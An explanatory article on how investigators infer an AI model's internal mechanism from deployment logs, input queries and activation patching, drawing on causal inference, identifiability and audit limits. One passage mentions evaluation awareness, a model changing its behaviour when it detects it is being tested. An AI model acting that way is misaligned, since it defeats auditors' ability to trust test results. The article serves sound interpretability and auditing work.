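# Inferring an AI system's internal mechanism from deployment logs and from interventions

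## Three kinds of evidence about a model, shown on one small example

Inferring an AI system's internal mechanism means working out, from evidence, the steps by which the system turns an input into an output. Most current systems are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and no programmer writes the steps down, so a model's developers may know little more than an outsider about how it turns a loan application into a refusal.

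An investigator can draw on three kinds of evidence. A *deployment log* is a record of the inputs a system received in use and the outputs it gave, none of which the investigator chose. In an *input experiment*, the investigator chooses the inputs, usually pairs that differ in one respect. This requires *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. In an *internal experiment*, the investigator changes activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, during a run and observes the effect on the output. This requires *white-box access*, the ability to read and change weights and activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

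The evidence bears on both a model's *function*, the complete table of which output goes with which input, and its *mechanism*, the set of internal steps that produce the table. A program can multiply 6 by 7 by adding up seven sixes or by looking up the answer, and you can't tell which from the output "42" alone. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines an internal mechanism as the causal relationship between a model's components and its inputs for a given behaviour, and contrasts the study of mechanisms with older techniques that only rank input features by their influence on the prediction.

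### A network as a set of equations

The theory of causal inference supplies a common language for all this. Its basic object is the *structural causal model*, which *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines as having four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, internal variables, a function that computes each internal variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Intervening on a variable X means setting it by hand, by replacing its function with a constant x, leaving every other function alone and recomputing. This is written do(X = x).

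A neural network fits the definition directly. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of activations, and Y is the output. Such a network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine the activations and the output.

Anyone who has a network's weights has all of its functions, whereas in medicine or economics nobody knows the functions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, concede that in an obvious sense the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, but a description in terms of weight tables and activation functions gives a human reader no understanding. They compare this to the position of a cognitive scientist, who can study the biochemistry of a brain or the behaviour of its owner, and can also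 look for the procedure in between, at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. An investigator with the weights is therefore looking for a short description that is faithful to equations they already have, while an investigator without the weights lacks both the description and the equations.

### What the log leaves open

A lending model has two inputs. R is repayment history (1 for good, 0 for bad) and Z is postcode (1 for one district, 0 for another). The log holds 1,000 cases, and R and Z have the same value in all of them. In 600 cases both were 1 and the model approved the loan; in the other 400 both were 0 and the model refused it.

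Four rules would produce this log: repayment history alone, postcode alone, and two combinations of them. A fairness auditor would worry about postcode alone, since where people live can stand in for their ethnicity. The table lists the inputs as (R, Z).

| Rule | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | Change in approval rate if every postcode were 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | approve | refuse | approve | refuse | 0 points |
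| Z | approve | refuse | refuse | approve | 100 points |
| R AND Z | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse | 60 points |
| R OR Z | approve | refuse | approve | approve | 40 points |

No other deterministic rule on these two inputs fits the log, because the log fixes two entries of a four-entry table and each missing entry can take either value. The two input combinations that occur in the log make up its *support*, the set of combinations with non-zero probability, and the four rules disagree only outside it.

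The last column keeps the repayment histories, 600 good and 400 bad, and changes only the postcodes. Under R AND Z, for instance, all 600 good payers get loans if every postcode is 1, and nobody does if every postcode is 0. This column shows the effect of changing postcodes, whereas the log shows only an association between postcodes and loans. In the log, all 600 applicants with Z = 1 got loans and none of the 400 with Z = 0 did. That association is perfect, but it is compatible with postcode having no effect.

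Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts such questions into three levels, which together make up the *causal ladder*. Association asks how seeing one thing should change belief in another. Intervention asks what happens if somebody sets a variable. The counterfactual level asks what would have happened in this same case had something been different: would this particular refused applicant have got the loan with the other postcode? (Yes under Z and under R OR Z, no under the other two rules.)

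Bareinboim and colleagues work through a drug example in which the levels give very different figures. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40% if nobody were. The observed rates differ from these because doctors mostly prescribed the drug for a symptom that only patients with a natural resistance to the disease ever showed, and resistant patients who took it survived. At the counterfactual level, about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. Pearl argues that no amount of passive observation can supply the interventional numbers, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved that lower levels do not determine higher ones for almost every structural causal model.

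An *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that a given kind of evidence cannot separate; for the lending log, it contains the four rules. A fact is *identifiable* if unlimited evidence of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) asks whether two different answers could both be consistent with everything an investigator could learn from "unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have". If they could, the answers are observationally equivalent and the quantity is not identifiable. Econometricians call the set of answers that remain possible the identified set. For the effect of postcode on the approval rate, that set is 0, 40, 60 or 100 points. (A lender that flipped coins on unfamiliar applicants could produce any figure between 0 and 100.) The log does identify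 the model's output on an applicant with R = 1 and Z = 1.

An equivalence class always depends on what the investigator can do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised. An investigator can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can by bringing a magnet near them.

### Two queries settle the rule

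With black-box access, the investigator can send the model applicants who do not appear in the log. The first query is (1,0), an applicant with good history and the wrong postcode. If the model approves, the remaining rules are R and (R OR Z); if it refuses, they are Z and (R AND Z). The query (0,1) then distinguishes between the two that remain. Two queries are enough to identify which of the four rules fits, which no number of logged cases could do, because R and Z always match in the log.

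This assumes that the model depends only on R and Z, always gives the same answer to the same input, and treats a test query as it would treat a customer. The last assumption can fail if the model shows *evaluation awareness*, meaning that its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. The investigator must also be able to send the inputs. Lewbel similarly notes that a laboratory experiment reveals outcomes only at the temperatures at which somebody can run it. If the lender's web form fetched repayment histories straight from a credit bureau, an auditor might be unable to submit (1,0) without finding a person who fits it.

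Counterfactuals are easier to test here than in medicine. Pearl observes that nobody can re-run an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Someone with access to the lending model can re-run it on an applicant, for example by taking the case (0,0), changing Z to 1 and leaving R alone. The result shows how the model treats the changed case, but not how the applicant would have fared in the other district, because growing up there might also have changed their repayment history.

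### One rule, two networks

Suppose the results of both queries show that the rule is R. The investigator now knows the model's decision for all four possible inputs, and postcode has no effect on any of them. This does not settle whether the model uses postcode internally.

The following two networks compute R. Each has two internal units, h₁ and h₂, and approves when at least one of them is 1. In the *copy network*, both units copy repayment history, so h₁ = R and h₂ = R. In the *split network*, the units divide the good payers by postcode, so h₁ = R AND Z, and h₂ = R AND NOT Z. An ordinary neural network can do this with thresholds, where h₁ switches on when R + Z exceeds 1.5 and h₂ switches on when R − Z exceeds 0.5. Every applicant with a good history switches on exactly one unit and nobody with a bad history switches on either, so the output equals R.

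The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so queries can't tell them apart, but an internal experiment can. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. For example, we can run the network on (1,0) and record the value of h₁. We then run it on (1,1), replace h₁ with the recorded value, and compute the rest of the network as usual.

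| Run | Copy network: h₁, h₂, output | Split network: h₁, h₂, output |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1, 1, approve | 1, 0, approve |
| (1,0) | 1, 1, approve | 0, 1, approve |
| (0,1) or (0,0) | 0, 0, refuse | 0, 0, refuse |
| (1,1), with h₁ from (1,0) | 1, 1, approve | 0, 0, refuse |

In the copy network, h₁ is 1 in both runs, so the patch changes nothing. In the split network, the patch switches off the only active unit, and the output flips to a refusal for a good payer. The two source runs differ only in postcode, so the flip shows that h₁ carries information about postcode and that the output depends on h₁. The split network uses postcode internally, although its output never depends on postcode.

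In this pair of networks, the investigator could have skipped the patch and just read the activations, because h₁ goes from 1 to 0 between (1,1) and (1,0) in the split network and stays at 1 in the copy network. But reading activations gives only evidence of association, even though the activations are inside the model. Suppose the copy network had a third unit that equals Z and that the output ignores. Anyone reading activations would find postcode there, but patching that unit would never change a decision. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for a language model that refuses harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusal, the evidence supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. Supporting a claim about the activation's effect requires changing it, and even then the evidence supports the claim only under the conditions tested. The three kinds of evidence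 do not correspond one to one with the three levels of the ladder, because input experiments and internal experiments are both interventions, on different variables.

The choice of inputs matters inside the network as well. Imagine an investigator who has white-box access but runs the split network only on the two logged inputs. The activations are 1, 0 on (1,1) and 0, 0 on (0,0). A network with h₁ = R and h₂ stuck at zero has exactly the same activations on those inputs, so every patch between the two runs gives the same result in both, and that network contains no trace of postcode. It took the unlogged input (1,0) to expose the split. (In a toy one can read the equation for h₁ and be done. With billions of weights one can't.)

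One reason to care how the split network works, even though it treats every applicant correctly, is that networks change. Engineers often prune units to reduce the computation a model needs. If they delete h₂, the copy network still computes R, but the split network computes R AND Z, which refuses every good payer from the wrong district. An auditor who tested all four inputs before the pruning would have passed both networks.

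The same freedom exists in larger networks. Consider a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input x by one table of weights and then another to get W₂W₁x. For any invertible Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change the hidden activations a great deal, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found networks of this type that solved a classification task perfectly while the hidden activations for the items, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. They also found that neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data narrows down the hidden activations, but robustness to noise in the weights does. This fits the pruning case, since networks with the same outputs can still respond differently to damage.

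He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two networks from noisy units that each compute whether an odd number of their inputs is on. One network contains feedback loops and the other is a one-way chain, but they have exactly the same input-output behaviour at a fixed delay, so input-output data at that delay provide no evidence about which network is which. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it belongs to in about 17 trials.

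He and colleagues also compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in random seed. On a task of supplying the right name at the end of a sentence, all ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate. To find which parts of each model determined the answer, the researchers looked at attention heads, the components that move information between words. They replaced some heads' outputs with the outputs the same heads produced on a prompt with a different answer, and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch its answer on more than 90% of prompts. The smallest set they found had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, three heads in three runs and five heads in the remaining run. The ten models surely differ on some inputs, so they are not as clean a case of one function with many mechanisms as the lending pair. But they do show that similar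 test scores are poor evidence of similar mechanisms.

Any claim about a real model can be compared with those in the lending example. Some claims are like the model's output on (1,1), which the log already contains. Others are like the choice among the four rules, which requires sending new inputs. "The model does not use postcode" may belong with the rules if the speaker means the model's decisions, or with the networks if the speaker means the steps behind them.

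### Unlimited data and more data

Failures of identifiability look a lot like problems of small sample size, but more data of the same kind doesn't fix them. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which concerns how to learn from data, from identification, which concerns what can be learned from the data at all. If R and Z always coincide among the lender's applicants, the same four rules fit a log of 1,000 cases and a log of a million. More data does improve the estimate of the approval rate among future applicants. The 1,000 cases give an estimate of 60%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, and 100,000 cases would reduce that margin to 0.3 points.

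If a log of 1,000 cases contains no applicant whose repayment history and postcode differ, an investigator cannot tell from those cases alone whether such applicants are rare or never reach the model. Suppose one applicant in 5,000 fits this description. A log of 1,000 cases then has about an 82% chance of containing none, while for a log of 25,000 the chance is under 1%, so a long enough log will eventually include both kinds of mismatch. But if the lender screens out these applicants before they reach the model, no log will ever contain one.

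He and colleagues combine both problems into a single number, which measures how much information each trial provides, on average and under the best design, for distinguishing the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. When the number is zero, as it is for queries to the copy and split networks, a procedure that limits false assertions to 5% can assert the claim at most 5% of the time even when it is true, regardless of sample size. When the number is positive, the claim can be established, but this requires at least log(1/α) divided by that number of trials, where α is the tolerated error rate. At 5% error and 0.01 units of information per trial, the minimum is about 300 trials.

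Internal experiments on large models have to rely on a sample of prompts, because nobody can run every prompt. Asiaee asks investigators to state which average they want to estimate, over which inputs and interventions, before working out how many runs they need. By the standard bound in that paper, estimating an average patching effect on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes 738 runs, and to within 0.01 about 18,400. Asiaee and colleagues tested the common practice of treating a sample average as the true average, using claims that a small set of heads is enough for a task. When such a claim was false by half a percentage point, it was wrongly accepted 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

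## What theory says a deployment log can settle

The observed survival rates in the drug example were misleading because natural resistance affected both who got the drug and who survived. By contrast, whatever led someone to send a model the input x can affect the output only through x. So if the log records the whole input, the output rates it shows for x are the rates an experimenter would get by sending x.

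To see this in symbols, write the output as Y = f(X, U), where X is the whole input and U is the randomness the system adds when it samples an answer. Then

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(f(x, U) = y | X = x) = P(f(x, U) = y) = P(Y = y | do(X = x)).

The second step needs U to be independent of X, which a working random-number generator ensures. Bareinboim and colleagues call the general condition "parents do/see", meaning that a variable responds to its direct causes in the same way whether somebody set their values or they arose by themselves. The equality holds only on the support of X, because P(y | x) is undefined for an input that never occurs.

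When customers choose their own inputs, they change how often each input x appears in the log but not what the model does with it. For example, most of a lender's applicants might come from one district. A log that kept cases because of their outputs, such as only the conversations that users complained about, would give a distorted picture of the model's behavior.

This result is useful for a lending model with two yes-or-no inputs, but a chatbot's input is the whole conversation, and long conversations rarely repeat word for word. The equality then holds for each logged conversation separately, and the log usually contains only one output for each. Investigators usually have broader questions, such as whether a woman's name in a job application changes the model's rating, and to answer them they have to compare groups of inputs that share a feature.

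### Single features

The equality fails for single features when features are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish an object's real features from the values someone plugs into the algorithm. Their example has two binary features that are always equal, each value occurring half the time, and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores the second feature. The table gives the model's expected output when an investigator observes a feature's value and when the investigator sets it.

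| Features with a given value | Expected output if observed | Expected output if set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| both = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ in the third row. Anyone who observes x₂ = 1 can infer that x₁ = 1, and therefore that the output is 1. But setting x₂ to 1 doesn't change x₁, which is 1 only half the time.

This affects a popular method of explaining models, which takes the gap between the output on one case and the average output and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is its Shapley value, the average change it makes over all the orders in which the features can be added. For the case (1,1) the gap is 1/2. In the "observed" column, adding x₂ first raises the expectation by 1/2 and adding it second leaves it unchanged, so x₂ gets a score of 1/4, half the gap, even though it has no effect on the output.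 In the "set" column, its score is zero. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the method's best-known software, SHAP, in 2017, proposed the "observed" version and used the "set" version as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right quantity and that attempts to "improve" it make it worse.

Someone who has only the log can't always compute the right quantity, though. The 1/2 in the third row is the average of f(1,1) and f(0,1), but the input (0,1) never occurs, so the log doesn't contain f(0,1). Janzing and colleagues can compute the average because they can evaluate f on any input.

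If the features are correlated but every combination occurs, the log is enough to separate their effects. Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant with a good repayment history and no one else. Its log holds 600 applicants from one district, 500 of them with good histories, and 400 from another, 100 of them with good histories. The approval rates are 83% and 25%, a gap of 58 percentage points. Among applicants with the same history, the gap is zero, which is the true effect of district on the model's decisions.

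With many features, an investigator would probably fit a second model to the log and vary its inputs instead. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a feature has a non-zero average effect in the fitted model exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome. The proof assumes that the data include every cause and no consequence of the outcome, that the fitted model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly, and that the statistical dependences in the data match the causal structure. When the outcome is another model's output, its direct causes are the inputs that model uses. A log in which two features always match fails the last condition, since the fitted model can rely on either.

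### Inputs that the log leaves out

The whole input to a deployed model usually includes more than what the user typed. It can include a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), memory from earlier conversations, documents that a search tool retrieved, and settings such as how long the model may reason. The version of the model and the server that handles the request also count as inputs here, because they can change the output. Call everything outside the log C. Then the log gives

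P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c | x),

while sending x on purpose across the system's ordinary mix of contexts gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c),

where both sums run over the values of C. The two differ when C affects the output and is correlated with x.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a question about drug doses 10% of the time under a hospital's system prompt and 90% of the time under a general one. Hospitals account for 20% of all traffic but 80% of the requests that ask this question. A log without system prompts shows a refusal rate of 26%. If the question made up the same share of traffic in every setting, the rate would be 74%. Neither figure is the model's refusal rate under either prompt.

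Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker case, in which two systems have the same causal diagram and the same observed data. In both, the outcome occurs in 1/4 of the cases where X = 1. If somebody sets X to 1, the outcome's probability is still 1/4 in one system but 5/8 in the other. The difference comes from a hidden variable that always equals X in ordinary use, so the data never show what happens when X and the hidden variable differ.

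Unlogged inputs have caused problems in practice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes Anthropic had made. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort. From 26 March a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. The changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Staff measured the effect of the system prompt by removing lines from it, and one evaluation then showed a 3% drop in quality.

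In an earlier case, the unlogged input was the server that handled each request. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) reports that a routing error that began on 5 August sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A change on 29 August increased the share, and many more users got worse answers while others noticed nothing. In a log that omitted the server's name, identical requests would seem to get good or bad answers at random. If the log had included it, an investigator could have compared requests by server.

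Fitting a second model to the log can also mislead when inputs are missing. If a lender's model reads an unlogged credit score that is correlated with postcode, a model fitted to the log will give weight to postcode. Cheng and colleagues accept some such stand-ins as substitutes for the missing cause. This makes sense for a biologist looking for leads, but it would give the wrong answer to a fairness auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model reads postcodes. Cheng and colleagues also proved that when some causes are missing, features that are neither causes nor stand-ins can show non-zero effects, and that a simple test of independence from the outcome catches only some of these features.

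### Inputs that the log never contains

Features that always vary together, like repayment history and postcode in the lending log, are a special case of missing support. Joshi and colleagues give the example of text data in which every change of sentiment comes with a change of topic. If so, no method can recover sentiment and topic separately from those data.

Missing support also matters when the log comes from one setting and the question concerns another. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Let snow occur with probability ε per test trip and δ per trip in the new setting, and let L be the difference between the average loss in snow and otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proved that any estimate of the average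 loss in the new setting, from m randomly sampled test trips, has a worst-case expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares two cars that behave identically except in snow. The sample contains no snowy trips with probability (1 − ε)^m, in which case it provides no evidence for telling the cars apart. Suppose it snows on one test trip in 10,000 and on a fifth of the owner's trips, and that one car always fails in snow and the other never does. After 1,000 test trips, any method of estimating the failure rate must be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for one of the two cars. More trips lower this bound unless the test data exclude snow, which makes ε zero.

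### The causal hierarchy theorem

The general result behind these failures is the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that lower levels of the causal ladder almost never determine higher ones, meaning they do so with probability zero for a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models. Association never determines intervention, because for every model there is another with the same observed data but different intervention effects.

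The way they construct the second model explains why. If any of the observed variables depend on one another, a single hidden cause can produce all of the dependence, without any observed variable affecting another. If the variables are independent, one can still affect another in situations that never arise. For example, suppose treatment and recovery are independent in the data, and half of the patients recover. In the first model, each depends on its own coin flip and the treatment does nothing. In the second, patients are treated exactly when two coins match. They recover if the first coin lands heads, or if they are treated when the first is tails and the second is heads. No patient is treated in that last situation because the coins don't match, so both models produce the same data. But if doctors treated everybody, 75% would recover in the second model and 50% in the first.

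The theorem is consistent with the equality for whole inputs because it concerns what data can establish without assumptions. The equality relies on knowing that the output comes after the input, that the system computes it from the input and independent noise, and that the log records all of the input. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible in general. They also prove that observational data determine the effect of every intervention when the investigator has the causal diagram, no hidden factor affects two of the variables, and the relevant combinations of values occur.

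The theorem shows that no better analysis of the same log can replace those assumptions. Evidence that the log is complete has to come from outside it, such as from the code that assembles the model's inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats deterministic models that share a history but differ under intervention as a small instance of the same result, and the rival lending rules fit that description. The amount of missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) presents a family of systems with n variables in which a description of constant length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the interventional ones requires a number of bits that grows with n². In that family, a system with ten times as many variables has roughly a hundred times as much information missing from even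 infinite observational data.

### Bounds from partial coverage

A log that can't determine a number may still confine it to a range. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model will break a rule in next year's traffic. The kinds of input in the log will make up 98% of that traffic, and the model breaks the rule on 0.1% of them. The auditor has no information about the other 2%, so the violation rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate is therefore at least 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.098% and at most 0.098% + 2% = 2.098%.

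The uncovered 2% accounts for the whole width of this range, so a longer log of the same kinds of input would not narrow it. A short log would widen it, because the 0.1% would be uncertain too. To guarantee a rate below 0.5%, the auditor would need a log that covers at least 99.6% of the traffic. Alternatively, the auditor could assume that violations are at most ten times as common on the uncovered inputs, which would lower the upper limit to 0.118%. That factor is hard to defend without testing some of those inputs, because inputs are often rare because they are strange or because somebody is trying to make the model misbehave.

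The auditor also needs a source for the 98% figure. A log records which inputs arrived in the past, but the auditor needs a forecast of future use to estimate what share of next year's traffic those inputs will represent.

### What the same applicant would have got

Questions about a single case are harder to answer if the model samples its outputs. Suppose a model approves an application 30% of the time under one name and 50% of the time under another, with everything else the same. These two rates don't determine how often it would approve the application under the second name but refuse it under the first on the same occasion.

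Let a be the share of occasions on which the system would approve under both names. Then the share approved only under the second name is 0.5 − a. Since a can't be below 0 or above 0.3, this share lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Every value in that range is compatible with the two approval rates, and the actual value depends on how the system uses its random numbers.

| How the system draws its random number | Approved under both names | Only under the second | Only under the first |
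|---|---|---|---|
| One draw between 0 and 1; approve if it is below the approval rate | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A fresh draw for each name | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| One draw; approve low draws under the first name and high draws under the second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the model refused an applicant under the first name, the chance that it would have approved them under the second is anywhere between 29% (0.2/0.7) and 71% (0.5/0.7). More logged cases, or separate queries under each name, would only make the estimates of the approval rates, 0.3 and 0.5, more precise. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes, however, that in a fully deterministic model the effects of interventions also determine the counterfactuals.

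In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) apply this to chatbots. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible token, and a sampler picks one. Chatzi and colleagues point out that many samplers match the same probabilities but would have picked different tokens from one another if the probabilities had been different. Without a description of the sampler, the log does not determine what the model would have written instead.

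They propose the Gumbel-max sampler, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Keeping the same random numbers and changing the probabilities gives the counterfactual. This sampler has counterfactual stability, meaning that it switches from the original token to another only if the other token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. If it picked A when the probabilities of A and B were 0.6 and 0.4, it will still pick A when they are 0.7 and 0.3. In the example with two names, this assumption reduces the range to a single number. Raising the approval rate from 0.3 to 0.5 can turn refusals into approvals but never the reverse, so the share approved only under the second name is exactly 0.2.

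Other reasonable samplers lack this property. Suppose token A's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, while B and C both rise from 0.3 to 0.45. A common method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments for A, B and C, in that order, and picks the token whose segment contains a random draw. A draw of 0.6 picks B before the change and C afterwards, even though B and C gained equally. A Gumbel-max sampler that picked B before the change would pick B again if the noise stayed the same. An engineer can look up which sampler a deployed system used, whereas in medicine nobody could check which description of the mechanism is right. If the system used a different sampler, the Gumbel-max answer doesn't describe the system that was deployed.

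A saved random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, lets an investigator replay the original draws instead of reasoning about all the draws that might have occurred. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes recording the noise, changing the input, and running the sampler again with the recorded noise. Answering a question about a past case this way still takes an experiment by someone with access to run the model. The seed alone may not be enough. Chatzi and colleagues note that if the changed input has a different number of tokens, the draws may no longer line up with the same steps, so they store the generator's state at every step. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that some software skips the random draw when only one token remains eligible, which puts every later draw out of step with a replay that doesn't skip it.

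*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that hosted models give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. A model that ran locally on one request at a time, with a fixed seed, reproduced its outputs exactly.

Seeds can also help when the log doesn't record the model version. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output tokens with those of a trusted copy of the model using the same seed. Within 300 tokens, this comparison distinguished the correct model almost perfectly from one with weights compressed to four bits each.

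### Two worlds with the same audit

An auditor often has to decide, for example, whether a company may deploy an update before the evidence determines the answer. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) work out the consequences of deciding anyway. They imagine a safe world and a harmful world that give the auditor the same record, or records with the same probabilities. The right decision is to deploy the update in the safe world and hold it back in the harmful one. The auditor may also abstain, with probability r.

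The auditor's decision depends only on the record and any private coin flips, and neither differs between the worlds. So the probabilities of deploying (p), holding (q) and abstaining (r) are the same in both. Deploying is an error in the harmful world and holding is an error in the safe world, so the error probabilities are p and q. They add to 1 − r, so the larger is at least (1 − r)/2. For example, an auditor who abstains 20% of the time must be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds.

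Behera and Payal say that the argument is standard. They contribute a benchmark that puts it into practice with 272 pairs of simulated worlds, of which 100 are about access permissions, 100 about scheduling and 72 about shared servers. Each pair ran for 50 rounds of updates, and all 13,600 records matched byte for byte between the safe and the harmful world. Each of nine decision procedures, some simple and some statistically elaborate, made the same decisions in both worlds of every pair. This was expected because the records were identical, so the result is a check that the benchmark leaks no hidden information. It is not evidence of how often real audits face such pairs.

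One of their illustrations describes such a pair. A hospital tests a rule that gives on-call doctors temporary permission to export records, and every stored test passes. In the safe world, the system cancels each permission before the next shift. In the harmful world, a separate program keeps renewing some of the permissions, and a later change sends more patients' records through the sessions with renewed permissions. That program's settings are an unlogged input, so further analysis of the test records could not reveal them.

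Behera and Payal then gave a monitoring program data from after the update, recording whether harm occurred in each case and to which group of people. The program approved an update only when the data showed with high confidence that the harm rate was at most 15% in every group, and held it back when they showed with high confidence that some group's rate was higher. After 1,000 observations, it had held back 63% of the harmful updates and approved none of the safe ones. By 5,000, it had decided all 272 pairs correctly.

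A second test varied the difficulty. The harm rates were 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points from the threshold, the affected group made up 2%, 10% or 50% of cases, and the program received either all of the outcomes or half. It reliably separated safe from harmful updates within 20,000 observations in only 4 of these 18 settings. In the hardest settings, where the group makes up 2% of cases and half the outcomes are missing, 20,000 attempts yield about 200 outcomes for that group. The program's formula then gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, nearly twice the largest gap in the test. A less conservative formula, which also allows the auditor to stop at any time, succeeded in 9 of the 18 settings.

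All of this assumes that each group's harm rate is stable, that outcomes go missing for reasons unrelated to harm, and that the auditor has listed the right groups in advance. If harmed patients are less likely to report back, the new data will have the same kind of gap as the old record, and collecting more data won't help.

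## What complete knowledge of inputs and outputs reveals about the inside

An investigator who knows a model's output for every possible input may still be unable to determine its mechanism, as with the copy and split lending networks. Those networks accept only four inputs, so their function is a table with four entries, which holds little information about the units behind it. If R and Z could take any value from 0 to 1, their outputs would differ for some inputs. At R = 0.6 and Z = 0.5, the split network refuses because R + Z is below 1.5 and R − Z is below 0.5, so neither of its units switches on. A copy network whose units switch on when R exceeds 0.5 approves. A richer function contains more information about the internals, and for some kinds of model it determines nearly all of them.

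### Weights of ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Here is a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x − 4).

Its graph is flat up to x = 1, where the first unit switches on and the slope becomes 2. At x = 4 the second unit switches on and the slope becomes 5. The graph therefore shows where each unit switches on and how much it adds to the slope.

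Two kinds of change to a network's weights leave its output the same for every input. One is listing the units in a different order. The other is multiplying a unit's incoming weight and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number. For example, 0.2·ReLU(10x − 10) equals 2·ReLU(x − 1) for every x.

Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that reordering and rescaling are often the only ambiguities, even in deep networks. With two inputs, the graph is a surface, and each first-layer unit puts a straight crease in it along the line where the unit switches on. The position of the crease gives the unit's weights, up to scale. A later unit's crease bends where it crosses an earlier unit's crease, because the earlier unit changes what the later one receives. The bends therefore show which unit comes first, and their size gives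 the weight between the two.

The theorem covers fully connected networks in which the creases of any two connected units cross and the function changes wherever a unit switches. It holds except for a set of weights with zero probability under any smooth distribution. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding's algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

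Recovering a network this way is as good for an investigator as white-box access. Rescaling changes the activations but not the results of activation patching, because a patched value ten times as large passes through an outgoing weight a tenth as large.

The weights of some networks can vary in more ways than this without changing the function. Stock and Gribonval (2021) point out in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* that if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be anything. Twin units, which switch at the same place, can divide their joint contribution in any proportion, so 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x − 1) is the same function as 4·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1). The copy network's two units are twins. Units can also be replaced by their mirror images, which are on exactly where the originals are off. For example, 2·ReLU(x − 1)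 − 2·ReLU(x − 4) and 6 + 2·ReLU(1 − x) − 2·ReLU(4 − x) are the same ramp, rising from 0 to 6.

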